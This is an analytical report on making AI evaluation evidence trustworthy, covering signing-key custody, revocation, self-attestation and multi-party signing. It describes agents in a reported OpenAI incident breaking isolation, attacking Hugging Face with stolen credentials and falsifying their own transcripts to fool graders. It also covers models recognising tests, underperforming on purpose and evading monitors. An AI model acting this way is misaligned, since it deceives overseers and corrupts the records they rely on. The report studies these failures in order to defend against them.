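The US State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, a month after the earliest known access. The signatures passed Microsoft's checks, but the department saw unusual activity in a log of mailbox access that it paid extra for. Microsoft did not realise until about 26 June that the hackers were signing tokens with its own key. The Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, but does not explain why the cancellation came before the discovery.

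The problem went unnoticed for at least a month. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the hackers may have started reading email earlier. They may have had the key for years. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It later found that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

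Microsoft cancelled the key and then every login that depended on it. No genuine Microsoft system was still signing with the key, so any further attempt to use it helped to identify the hackers. Tokens signed with other keys would not have identified them in this way, but Microsoft replaced other signing keys too. The Cyber Safety Review Board considers it unresolved whether the hackers had reached any of those keys.

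The Board recommends changing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and keeping records of access to a key for at least two years after it expires. It also recommends recording every token when it is issued and rejecting any token not on record, much as DigiNotar's emergency list did for certificates. An evaluator could publish a similar list of the reports she has signed, so that a thief with her key would also have to get a forged report onto the list.

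### What happens to old reports

Microsoft could cancel its tokens with little disruption because people could log in again. Revoking a key used to sign evaluation reports causes more trouble because a report may need to remain credible for years after its author signs it.

Suppose an evaluator signs one report a month with the same key. A thief copies the key on 1 June, and the evaluator finds out and revokes it on 1 September. If an outside service timestamped her March report in March, its signature is still good evidence, because the thief did not have the key then. Without that timestamp, readers can't tell whether the report predates the theft, because the thief could write a false report in August, date it 14 March and sign it with the genuine key. They would have to doubt every report without an outside timestamp, including the genuine ones.

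A timestamp from July does not show who signed a report, because both the evaluator and the thief had the key by then. The evaluator would have to check the July report against her own records and sign it again with a new key. She can do the same for older reports, but readers then have to trust her records, which the thief may also have altered.

The revocation notice should therefore give both the reason and the date from which the key was unsafe. If the evaluator retires a key because she has changed jobs, and nobody else has ever had it, her old signatures remain valid. If somebody stole it, readers need a cut-off date. When the date of theft is unknown, as in Microsoft's case, the cautious cut-off is the last day she can show the key was safe. Without access records, that may be the day she created it, and then none of the reports she signed with it could be trusted, even with perfect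 timestamps.

If a hardware security module prevents intruders from copying the key, only signatures made during the break-in are suspect, provided the evaluator can tell when it began and ended. The module should send its log to a separate machine. DigiNotar's supplier had recommended this, but DigiNotar had not done it.

Rotating the signing keys monthly also helps if the evaluator destroys the old private keys, as in forward-secure logging, and keeps only the public keys that readers need to check earlier reports. A thief who steals the June key then cannot forge a report under the March key.

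The timestamp has to come from a system the thief does not control. If the evaluator's own network produces it, an intruder who can use her signing key can probably also stamp a false date. Outside services carry some risk too, and Sigstore acknowledges that the operator of its log could fake times much more easily over short periods than long ones. A timestamp from a month before the theft is therefore more convincing than one from an hour before it.

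### Who should hold the keys

A developer that holds a signing key can sign any score it likes. That is acceptable for a seal on the developer's own reports, but not for an outside evaluator's signature, which readers want as protection against the developer. AI agents with access to the developer's credentials may also be able to sign with its key.

The evaluator is a better custodian than the developer of the keys that sign her reports. She knows which version she approved, and the developer cannot alter the score without invalidating her signature. Her weakness is likely to be security. DigiNotar specialized in certificates and still lost control of its keys, and an evaluation firm with twenty staff may have nobody who works on security full-time. The firm could rent a hardware security module from a cloud company, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so it should avoid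 keeping its key with a company whose models it tests.

A regulator does not depend on the developer for fees, but readers might take its signature as official approval of a report it had never checked. Its key would also be a target for foreign intelligence services, and readers in other countries might not trust it. A regulator could more usefully publish a list of evaluators' public keys, announce revocations and timestamp reports, none of which requires the evaluators' private keys. A dishonest regulator could still list a false public key, so the list should be in a transparency log that evaluators can check.

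Chip makers have little reason to care about a particular score, though they do sell chips to the developers. They hold the keys that certify their chips, but the keys that sign test results are inside machines that the developer may own. TEE.fail showed that cheap equipment can extract those signing keys. A chip maker's own key covers a very large number of machines. If someone stole it, readers would have to doubt attestations from every chip it certifies, no matter which developer uses the chip.

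A group of five in which any three can sign is the hardest custodian to rob or pressure, because no single member can forge a signature or block a genuine one. It is also slow, so it suits rarely used keys. Sigstore's five keyholders hold its root keys, while individuals do the everyday signing with short-lived keys.

AI evaluation could copy that arrangement. Evaluators, a regulator, a university and perhaps a developer could jointly control the key used to sign the list of approved evaluators, and each evaluator would sign their own reports. If the group also had to sign every report, its members would probably start approving reports they had not read.

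## When the system under audit helps to make the evidence

A well-guarded signing key gives readers little assurance if the AI model under test wrote the signed report. Developers now use models to write test software, grade answers, read transcripts and draft documents, and they sometimes give this work to the model they are testing. The result is self-attestation, or evidence about a system that the system itself produced, graded or signed.

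### Six jobs a model can do in its own evaluation

How much damage self-attestation can do depends on the model's job.

| The model's job | What it could distort | What could reveal the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the answers | How able or how safe it appears | Other tests, or a study of the model's internal workings |
| Writes or repairs the test code | Which answers count as correct, and which runs count at all | A person who reads the changes, or a trial run with answers whose score is already known |
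| Grades the answers | The score | A second grader |
| Analyses the transcripts | Which incidents people hear about | A person who reads some transcripts directly |
| Drafts the report | Emphasis, wording and omissions | A comparison with the underlying data |
| Can use the signing key | Who appears to have approved the report | The signer's own list of approved reports |

In every evaluation, the model supplies the answers, and even this limited role can make the record misleading. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the hidden original, copied it into its submission and received a reward for success. A training log could record that reward accurately, and anyone who re-ran that stretch of training from the log would get matching weights, but the recorded success would still be misleading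 evidence of a skill the model had not shown.

A model that repairs the test code has more influence, because the code determines what counts as a failure. The Cambridge prototype's accuracy was 51.4% or 57.4%, depending on how the software treated unreadable answers. A model asked to repair such software could choose either rule without dishonest intent, and an engineer in a hurry might accept either.

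A model that drafts the report could mislead readers without changing any figures. For example, it could mention a failed safety test in one sentence near the end and describe the successful ones at length. If it can also use the signing key, the report could reach readers without anyone else seeing it first.

### Where the trust boundary should lie

A trust boundary separates components whose records readers rely on from components that might falsify them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists misaligned AI agents among the threats to AI systems, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations, and calls for tamper-proof logging. An evaluator who takes this threat seriously should treat the agent like an employee under investigation, who may keep working but should not hold the only record of the work.

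The safest place for the line depends on what the agent can change, which may be more than it is allowed to change. The agent's side includes the model, its working files, the computer where it runs commands and any log stored there. The recorder, the clock, the grader, the final store of transcripts and the signing key belong on the other side. If the agent breaks into one of these, readers can't trust what that component records afterwards, and they may have to doubt its older records too.

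The boundary can also fail without a break-in. If a developer asks the model to repair the grader, the grader is no longer independent of the model, at least until someone else has checked the repair.

### Falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

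OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records at its offices for a total of six days. They came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

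Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer, though OpenAI had not included such a check. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some succeeded. Those that did gained control of software that the record of their actions depended on, so a transcript could show a command that the machine had not run or a result that the command had not produced.

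METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, and estimates the share of affected transcripts at over 7%. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, such as a harmless command followed by a result it could not have produced. METR looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but cannot rule them out, because a sufficiently good falsification would leave no trace in the transcript. It argues that if agents had produced falsifications that good, some transcripts would probably also show attempts of middling quality. This argument is reasonable and makes wholesale falsification unlikely.

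OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. But this assurance covers only what OpenAI's staff did to the files. It could be true even if agents had falsified entries before any employee saw them. An organisational seal would not have exposed those entries either.

The transcripts also gave only an approximate start and end time for each run, without times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them itself and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The missing times made it harder to establish which agent had copied which. One apparent case of tampering seemed to happen before the agents' main message board existed. METR now thinks that either the time or the order of entries was wrong, or that no tampering took place.

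The agents had trouble with false identities too. On 13 July one accidentally posted under another agent's name, and some began signing their messages. At least 19 published public keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed that name.

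### Two accounts of the logs

METR and OpenAI describe the effect of the tampering differently. METR writes that agents used their most advanced method "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts." OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both statements could be true. According to METR, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not use a model to check transcripts for cheating, so a false entry could not have misled one. OpenAI's monitors might also read a separate log that the agents never reached. But OpenAI does not explain how such a log would differ from the transcripts it gave METR. If the log and the transcripts are the same, OpenAI's statement is wrong about the monitors.

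METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope of the investigation. METR guesses that if OpenAI had used a model to check for cheating, that model would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. This guess counts somewhat against the idea of a separate, cleaner log for graders, but it does not cover monitors. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing, for a few of the 96 transcripts, what its monitors saw at the same points.

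Both organisations found that the agents appeared to be trying to fool automated graders, but saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, so three researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days. METR gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

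GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased OpenAI research model accounted for all or nearly all of the rest. The investigators were therefore relying on one of the models under investigation for an account of what had happened.

The copies made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR was also concerned that they described the agents too charitably. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first copy's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second copy to review the analysis, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour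 sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

METR noticed no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied about the transcripts, but is not confident that it would have detected one. Its researchers checked examples by hand where they could, but this was difficult because short passages made little sense without the surrounding context, and the copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

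Even the count of 96 falsified transcripts came from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR knows that the search missed some cases, so 96 is best read as a minimum. The count would also be too low if GPT-5.6 Sol was too charitable to the agents. A finding against a model is generally safer to accept from a related model than a finding in its favour. The count is therefore more convincing than the conclusion that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, which also depended on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol.

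### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test software

Anthropic had acknowledged a similar problem in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, has a section on how far those tests relied on the model's help. Staff used Opus 4.6 extensively through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read and change software, to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure".

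Anthropic identifies the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software that measures it. The company adds that as models improve and deadlines stay tight, staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

Anthropic does not believe the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, and gives two reasons. It considers models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this model. The reason based on training methods does not depend on the software that Opus 4.6 repaired. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason, because some tests that might have found such goals may have run on that software.

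Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 also argues that the model was unable to undermine the assessment of its alignment, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks. This point is useful because secretly biasing a large set of tests would be difficult. But evidence of the model's limits also comes from watching it work, and a model that deliberately held back would look unreliable too.

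Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model. Their findings are better evidence on this question than Anthropic's own, if those groups used software that Opus 4.6 had not repaired. In its review of the risk report, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR also had the impression that similar misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

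Anthropic has since used its models to measure how much of its research they do. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside companies like Anthropic. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

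The models were therefore judging how much credit models deserved. Ratings that were too high would exaggerate Anthropic's progress, while low ones could hide a change that regulators want to know about. If the same model made all the ratings, a consistent bias would affect the trend less than the 26% figure. Anthropic could check for bias by asking the staff who worked on a random sample of projects to rate them without seeing the models' ratings.

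Outside measurements can test part of the claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR had its own estimates of the length of tasks that several Claude models could complete, and unpublished evidence from Anthropic. Task-length estimates can show whether a model is capable of leading a project, but not whether it led one inside the company.

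### Tests that the model recognises

A model can mislead evaluators without tampering with the test software, the grader or the log. If it recognises a test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also underperform on purpose, for instance on a test of whether it can help make a weapon, where a low score would suggest the model is safe.

A signature cannot reveal either problem. Suppose one model scores 32% on a dangerous-capability test because it can do no better, and a second model could score 82% but gives exactly the same answers as the first. The two transcripts differ only in the model's identity. Signatures, timestamps and hardware attestations would be equally valid for both, so none of them could show which model scored below its ability.

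There is good evidence from 2026 that models can recognise tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card, which reports that the model can often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it does not mention this in writing. Searching the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would therefore miss many cases. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this recognition was not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will recognise tests more often and mention it less.

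Anthropic tried to measure the effect by repeating several evaluations while suppressing patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. Some misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly going along with harmful instructions, while other results changed little. This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look slightly safer than it was. The method could underestimate the effect if the researchers didn't find the right patterns. METR recommended deeper investigation of test recognition, and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

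There is less evidence of deliberate underperformance, though Anthropic took the possibility seriously enough to give it a separate section in the system card. The agents in the OpenAI incident were trying to raise their scores. But they put great effort into defeating a check that did not exist, which shows that models may tailor evidence to the check they expect.

An evaluator can look for hidden ability by giving the model a reason to do well, training it briefly on similar tasks or comparing its scores on related tests. If the model writes excellent laboratory instructions for a harmless virus but fails at basic steps in a weapons test, she should ask why. She needs access to the model to do this, not just a signed transcript. METR could not run such checks on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

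### The circularity argument

These cases support a general objection to self-attestation:

1. Readers need an evaluation because they do not yet know whether they can trust the model.
2. The evaluation relies on evidence that the model produced, graded or could have altered.
3. That evidence is reliable only if the model did its part honestly and competently.
4. The only reason to believe that it did so comes from the same evaluation.
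5. The evaluation therefore assumes part of what readers want it to prove.

If the premises are true, it follows only that the evaluation alone is not enough to judge the model's safety, not that the model is unsafe or the score is wrong.

Anthropic tries to reject the fourth premise by arguing from its training methods, which it offers as a reason to trust the model that does not come from the evaluation. That reason rests partly on experience with earlier models, which also had to be evaluated. Anthropic says its evaluations rely more and more on models, so older evidence should suffer less from the problem. But older evidence is also about weaker models, so it is a less certain guide to new ones.

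The other ways to avoid this circularity are to keep some evidence out of the model's reach, or to have someone or something other than the model check the evidence.

### A recorder outside the model's reach

The best way to protect records of an agent's actions is to use a recorder that the agent cannot control. The software that carries out the agent's commands should keep the log, run outside any environment the agent can enter, and sign each entry with a key the agent cannot use. A hash chain, outside timestamps and keys that the recorder destroys after use would protect earlier entries if an agent later broke in.

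Resetting the agent's working environment should add an entry to the record without removing any existing ones. Most of the transcripts METR examined were missing a little activity, partly because resets had removed it. A machine should also receive passwords or model weights only after hardware attestation has shown which software it started with.

These measures would still fail if an agent took over the software that runs its commands, because that software would sign false entries. A second record would help. One recorder could keep each command as the model wrote it, and another could keep the command the machine ran. If the two records differed, an investigator would know that something had interfered between the model and the machine. The agent would have to corrupt both recorders in matching ways to avoid discovery.

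Developers should not assume that a model cannot reach a recorder just because they designed it to be out of reach. OpenAI's agents got through several barriers that the company had expected to hold. OpenAI now recommends several independent security controls for each purpose and warns that models may attack the controls. Even a perfect recorder would not correct a biased grader or prevent a model from recognising the test.

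### A different model as grader

A second model can catch mistakes that the tested model would repeat, but only if the two fail in different ways. Suppose each of two graders misses 10% of the cheating in a set of transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the cheating gets past both. If half of each grader's misses come from a weakness they share, about 5.3% gets past both, so the second grader helps much less.

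Copies of one model are likely to share many weaknesses, as the two charitable accounts of the Hugging Face code change suggest. Different models from one company may also behave alike. The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol both joined the attack and used the same message board. A grader from another company would probably be more independent, but the developer might have to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An evaluator could avoid this by running a downloadable model on her own machines, though it might be less capable than the model it was grading.

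The tested model can also try to trick its grader. OpenAI reports that models involved in the incident sometimes produced output designed to do this. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. A different grader is therefore worth using, but an evaluator should first test it on transcripts in which she has hidden known examples of cheating.

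### Samples that people check

Checking a random sample of the model's work by hand is a very effective way to catch common errors. If a grader wrongly passes 10% of the answers, a person who re-marks a random 100 of them will find about ten mistakes. She does not need to trust the grader if she chooses the sample and sees the original answers.

Random samples, like spot checks of training runs, are much worse at finding rare false entries than common ones. Suppose each of METR's 1,300 transcripts contained 1,000 actions, and 96 of the transcripts contained one false entry each. A person who checked 1,000 random actions would have a 7% chance of seeing a false entry, and would need to check about 40,600 for a 95% chance. A model can search everything and suggest where to look, but a person who reads only what the model suggests is no longer checking an independent sample. She should divide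 her time between the model's suggestions and passages she picks at random.

People can also give evidence that never passes through the test software. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits of Anthropic's automated tests for whether it could do a junior researcher's job, so the company surveyed 16 employees. None believed the model could fully replace such a researcher with the supporting software available then or soon, though some thought sufficiently powerful software might change that. Opus 4.6 could not have biased this survey by altering code, but the sample was small and everyone in it worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

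### Independent records of the same events

An auditor can compare records from two different systems without fully trusting either. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that it could see only a little over 90% of that activity because the transcripts had gaps. METR could not have estimated this coverage from the transcripts alone.

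The message board was not a perfect record either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out. Daily copies made by an outside party would have removed most of that doubt.

Records from outside OpenAI helped establish that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its investigation began on 19 July with a security alert about unusual activity on its network, not with anything in the agents' transcripts. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting an attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the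 agents kept their files. The agents had broken into systems at both companies, but they would have had to alter matching records at each to hide the connection.

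## Dividing the claims among several signers

An evaluation report, like the matching records at OpenAI and Hugging Face, is harder to falsify if it draws on several parties, each vouching only for what it is well placed to know. For example, a chip can record which weights it loaded, but only a person can judge whether the test was hard enough.

### Six claims in one evaluation

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. An outside evaluator tests the model on 1,000 tasks that she keeps secret, and it completes 319. The test runs in TEEs on machines that belong to a university, so the developer has no physical access to them. The report gives the score as 0.319 and concludes that the model is safe enough to release. The report makes six claims, and no single signer could check them all.

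| Claim | Signer best placed to know | Evidence the signer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tested weights are the deployed weights | Chips in the university's machines and in the developer's servers | A hash of the weights at the test and at every start of the service |
| The stated test ran | The university's chips, backed by the university's own record of the job | A hash of the test and its software |
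| Every run is included | The log's operator and an outside witness, plus a named manager for runs on the developer's own machines | Registrations made before each run, a count of the copies of the test, and records of computer use |
| The scores were computed as stated | A second evaluator | The transcripts and the scoring code |
| The test drew out the model's full ability | The lead evaluator | Permission to train the model further, switch off its filters and study its internal workings |
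| The risk conclusion follows | The lead evaluator, by name | The other five signed claims, and the developer's plans for the release |

A chip is a good signer for the claim about the weights because nobody can compare two sets of weights by eye. But Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often change a model after outside testers have seen it. Even a harmless change produces a new hash. They suggest a signed history of the model's versions, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

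Another check is to repeat the test on the released model. With 1,000 fresh tasks of the same difficulty, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.04 about one time in twenty, so a second score of 0.33 would be reassuring but 0.45 would not. The evaluator needs fresh tasks because any task it runs passes through the developer's servers and can't serve as a secret test again.

Completeness is the hardest claim to assign because the developer knows most about its private runs and also has the strongest reason to hide them. The manager's statement is weak evidence on its own, but it gives a regulator somebody to question if a hidden run is discovered.

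An evaluator can sign a list of the methods she tried, how long she spent on them and the best result she got, but she can't honestly sign a statement that 0.319 is the most the model could ever score. Her risk conclusion should also be conditional, stating that the risk is acceptable if the other five claims are true and the developer releases the model with the filters it described.

### Four ways the design can fail

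The table below shows which claims readers can still rely on if one thing goes wrong at a time.

| Claim | Dishonest developer | Captured evaluator | Stolen hardware key | Model that interferes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights match | Yes | Yes | In doubt | Yes |
| Stated test ran | Yes | Yes | In doubt | In doubt |
| Every run included | Only for the secret test | No | In doubt | Yes |
| Scores computed as stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | In doubt |
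| Full ability drawn out | In doubt | No | Yes | In doubt |
| Risk conclusion follows | In doubt | No | In doubt | In doubt |

A dishonest developer could not change the score or swap the weights without leaving a mismatch. But it could train the model to hide its hacking skill unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and every signature would still be valid. The lead evaluator might uncover the skill by briefly training the model on hacking tasks, but she could not be sure.

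An evaluator worried about losing her next contract could give the developer the questions in advance so it can prepare, stop testing early and write a lenient conclusion, but she could not alter what the chips, the university and the second evaluator had signed. To protect the claims about ability and risk as well, a second expert would have to sign them separately, and someone other than the developer should choose that expert.

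With a stolen hardware key, a forger could claim that a test had run when it had not. The university's record of its jobs would contradict that claim. No such record backs up the attestation from the developer's servers, so readers could check it only against the repeated test. The forger could also pose as one of the university's machines and receive a copy of the secret questions. The developer owns the servers that customers use, and TEE.fail showed how cheaply an owner can extract a key, so readers should expect a dishonest developer to have extracted one.

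Before the model produces its first word, the chips have hashed the weights and the test software, and the run is already registered in the log. The model can't undo either step, but it could take over the software while the test is running. The second evaluator would probably notice if the model had only tricked the automatic grader, but she would grade a falsified transcript as if it were real.

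If the lead evaluator had signed the whole report alone, capturing her would have put all six claims in doubt, instead of only three. Each of the four failures still casts doubt on the risk conclusion, because that conclusion depends on the other five claims. Dividing the claims therefore helps readers locate a problem more than it protects the risk conclusion.

### Seismic stations on the watched state's territory

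Nuclear test-ban monitoring is the closest precedent, because its sensors stand on the territory of the states being monitored. Gustavus Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, describes the problem that Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, faced in the early 1970s. Sandia had designed seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed test ban. The Americans needed to know that the Soviets could not send false readings, and the Soviets needed to read everything the stations sent so that the Americans could not use the stations to transmit other information.

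In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station sent its readings unencrypted and added a short code, computed from the readings with a secret key that only the Americans knew. The Soviets could read the data at once but could not tell whether the code concealed a message, so the Americans handed over each key after use to let them check the code by recomputing it. By changing keys often, the designers could shorten the wait to roughly the time a signal takes to make a round trip by satellite.

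Public-key signatures removed the wait. The private key would be inside the sensor package in a borehole and would be erased if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviets and other countries would all have the public key.

The Americans had created the private key, so they could still have forged readings of a Soviet explosion. That was tolerable if the United States meant only to leave the treaty, because it knew it had not forged anything. But the readings were useless for persuading the United Nations, since the Soviets could call any incriminating data an American forgery.

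Sandia considered one key made from secret parts that each party would supply, but the parties would still have had to trust shared equipment. The solution was a chain of separate signing devices. The host country, the monitoring country and an arbiter would each build one and keep its private key secret, and each device would work on the output of the others. All the parties would share the keys for checking signatures. A forger would need every private key, and the host could not disown a reading by publishing its own private key. If the host and the arbiter conspired, the monitoring country would still know which readings were genuine, though it might be unable to convince anyone else.

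Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* calls this a complete technical solution, in which each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. But the paper assumes that the sensors work and that cheaters can manipulate only the data.

An AI developer, an evaluator and a regulator could chain three recorders in the same way, so that none of them could rewrite a transcript alone. Seismic monitoring also assumes that the sensor does not affect the explosion it measures. That assumption is harder to make in AI evaluation, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

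### Who holds the station keys now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has a worldwide network of monitoring stations. According to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), each station signs its data with a private key generated inside a security token. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports any intrusion. The data centre in Vienna and national centres check the signatures, and the Vienna centre does not use data that fail this check to detect events. Commands to a station also need signatures. Analysts compare each station's signals with those from other stations, which could expose false data even if the signature is valid.

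States nominate the people who handle these keys. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes a course, scheduled for April 2026, that teaches them to generate a station's keys and install its certificates. A monitored state's nominee may therefore create the key that signs data about that state, so other people have to watch the process.

Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how one international monitoring body divided the job of vouching for a key among several people. They do not name the body, but its sensors, data centres and mutually suspicious member states closely match those of the test-ban network. A team creates the key pair at the station, and observers there sign the message that carries the public key to headquarters. A minimum number of authorised operators must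 agree before the system issues a certificate. The designers considered threshold signatures but found no practical version for the signature method that several states preferred, so they enforced the minimum through procedure instead.

The arrangement worked, but at least six contractors had to agree on technical details, and some underground and underwater detectors could not produce a standard certificate request. Users who understood the system were satisfied that it worked but disliked the burden, which those who did not understand it tended to consider excessive. Crawford and Chadwick conclude that distributing trust means, above all, distributing it among people.

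They also report that the member states would not let the organisation speak for them on what the data proved. The stations vouch for the readings, and each state draws its own conclusion. In the hacking example, the equivalent would be publishing five signed claims and leaving each reader to judge the risk.

### How soon the AI mechanisms could be ready

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many ways for rival countries to check each other's AI evaluations. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means the project is very difficult technically or politically hopeless. The times below cover design and introduction.

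| Mechanism | Claim it supports | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its own results | None with much confidence | High | Under 1 year |
| TEE compares hashes at test and deployment | Weights match | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Signed history of model versions | Weights match | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Repeat of the test after release | Weights match | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Test inside a TEE | Stated test ran | Medium | 1–4 years |
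| Data centre that both sides trust | Stated test ran | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Accounting for all chip use | Every run included | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Several, especially every run included | High | Under 1 year |
| Proof that the test drew out full ability | Full ability drawn out | Medium | 1–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart made these quick estimates in November 2024 and have little confidence in them. The estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government has shown anything close to that since, so the longest estimate being six years is not a reason to expect the whole list by 2030.

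The most doubtful rating is the "medium" for proof of full ability, because Scher and Thiergart say such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Google's pilot suggests that the hashing methods are much closer to use. However, Scher and Thiergart's report is about governments that might attack the hardware. A domestic regulator could accept less secure chips if it could also inspect the building and question the staff.

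### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates "very uncertain."

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
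|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly prompts to the model, with some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment, and abilities that need skilled probing |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internal access, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and company records | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring equipment |
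| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Under AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. She could report that she found no sign of dangerous hacking ability in three weeks, but could not rule out that the company had hidden something. AAL-2 covers much more of the six-claim example. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for deliberate underperformance, and use statistical signatures of the model's behaviour to check that the audited model is the deployed one. They can catch a company that selectively reports favourable results, but they still assume that it is not actively deceiving them.

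A dishonest developer therefore remains a serious problem until the two highest levels. AAL-3 includes records of computer use that could reveal large undisclosed training runs. It also requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors, which addresses the problem of the captured evaluator. AAL-3 still assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 uses several teams that share no equipment or suppliers, and involves destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering.

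Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both with heavy investment, but said AAL-4 was not feasible at the time.

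One label for the whole audit can hide large differences between claims. In the hacking example, the hashes might meet a standard close to AAL-4 while the evidence about full ability was no better than AAL-1. A report that gave each claim its own level would be more useful, and the overall verdict should not get a higher level than the weakest claim it depends on.

### Cost, delay and secrets

Adding signers costs money. An AAL-2 audit for $1 million would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but a small company adapting an existing model might spend more on the audit than on the model. It is therefore sensible to reserve the full set of signers for dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues also expect automation to reduce costs, though they concede that auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the stakes rise.

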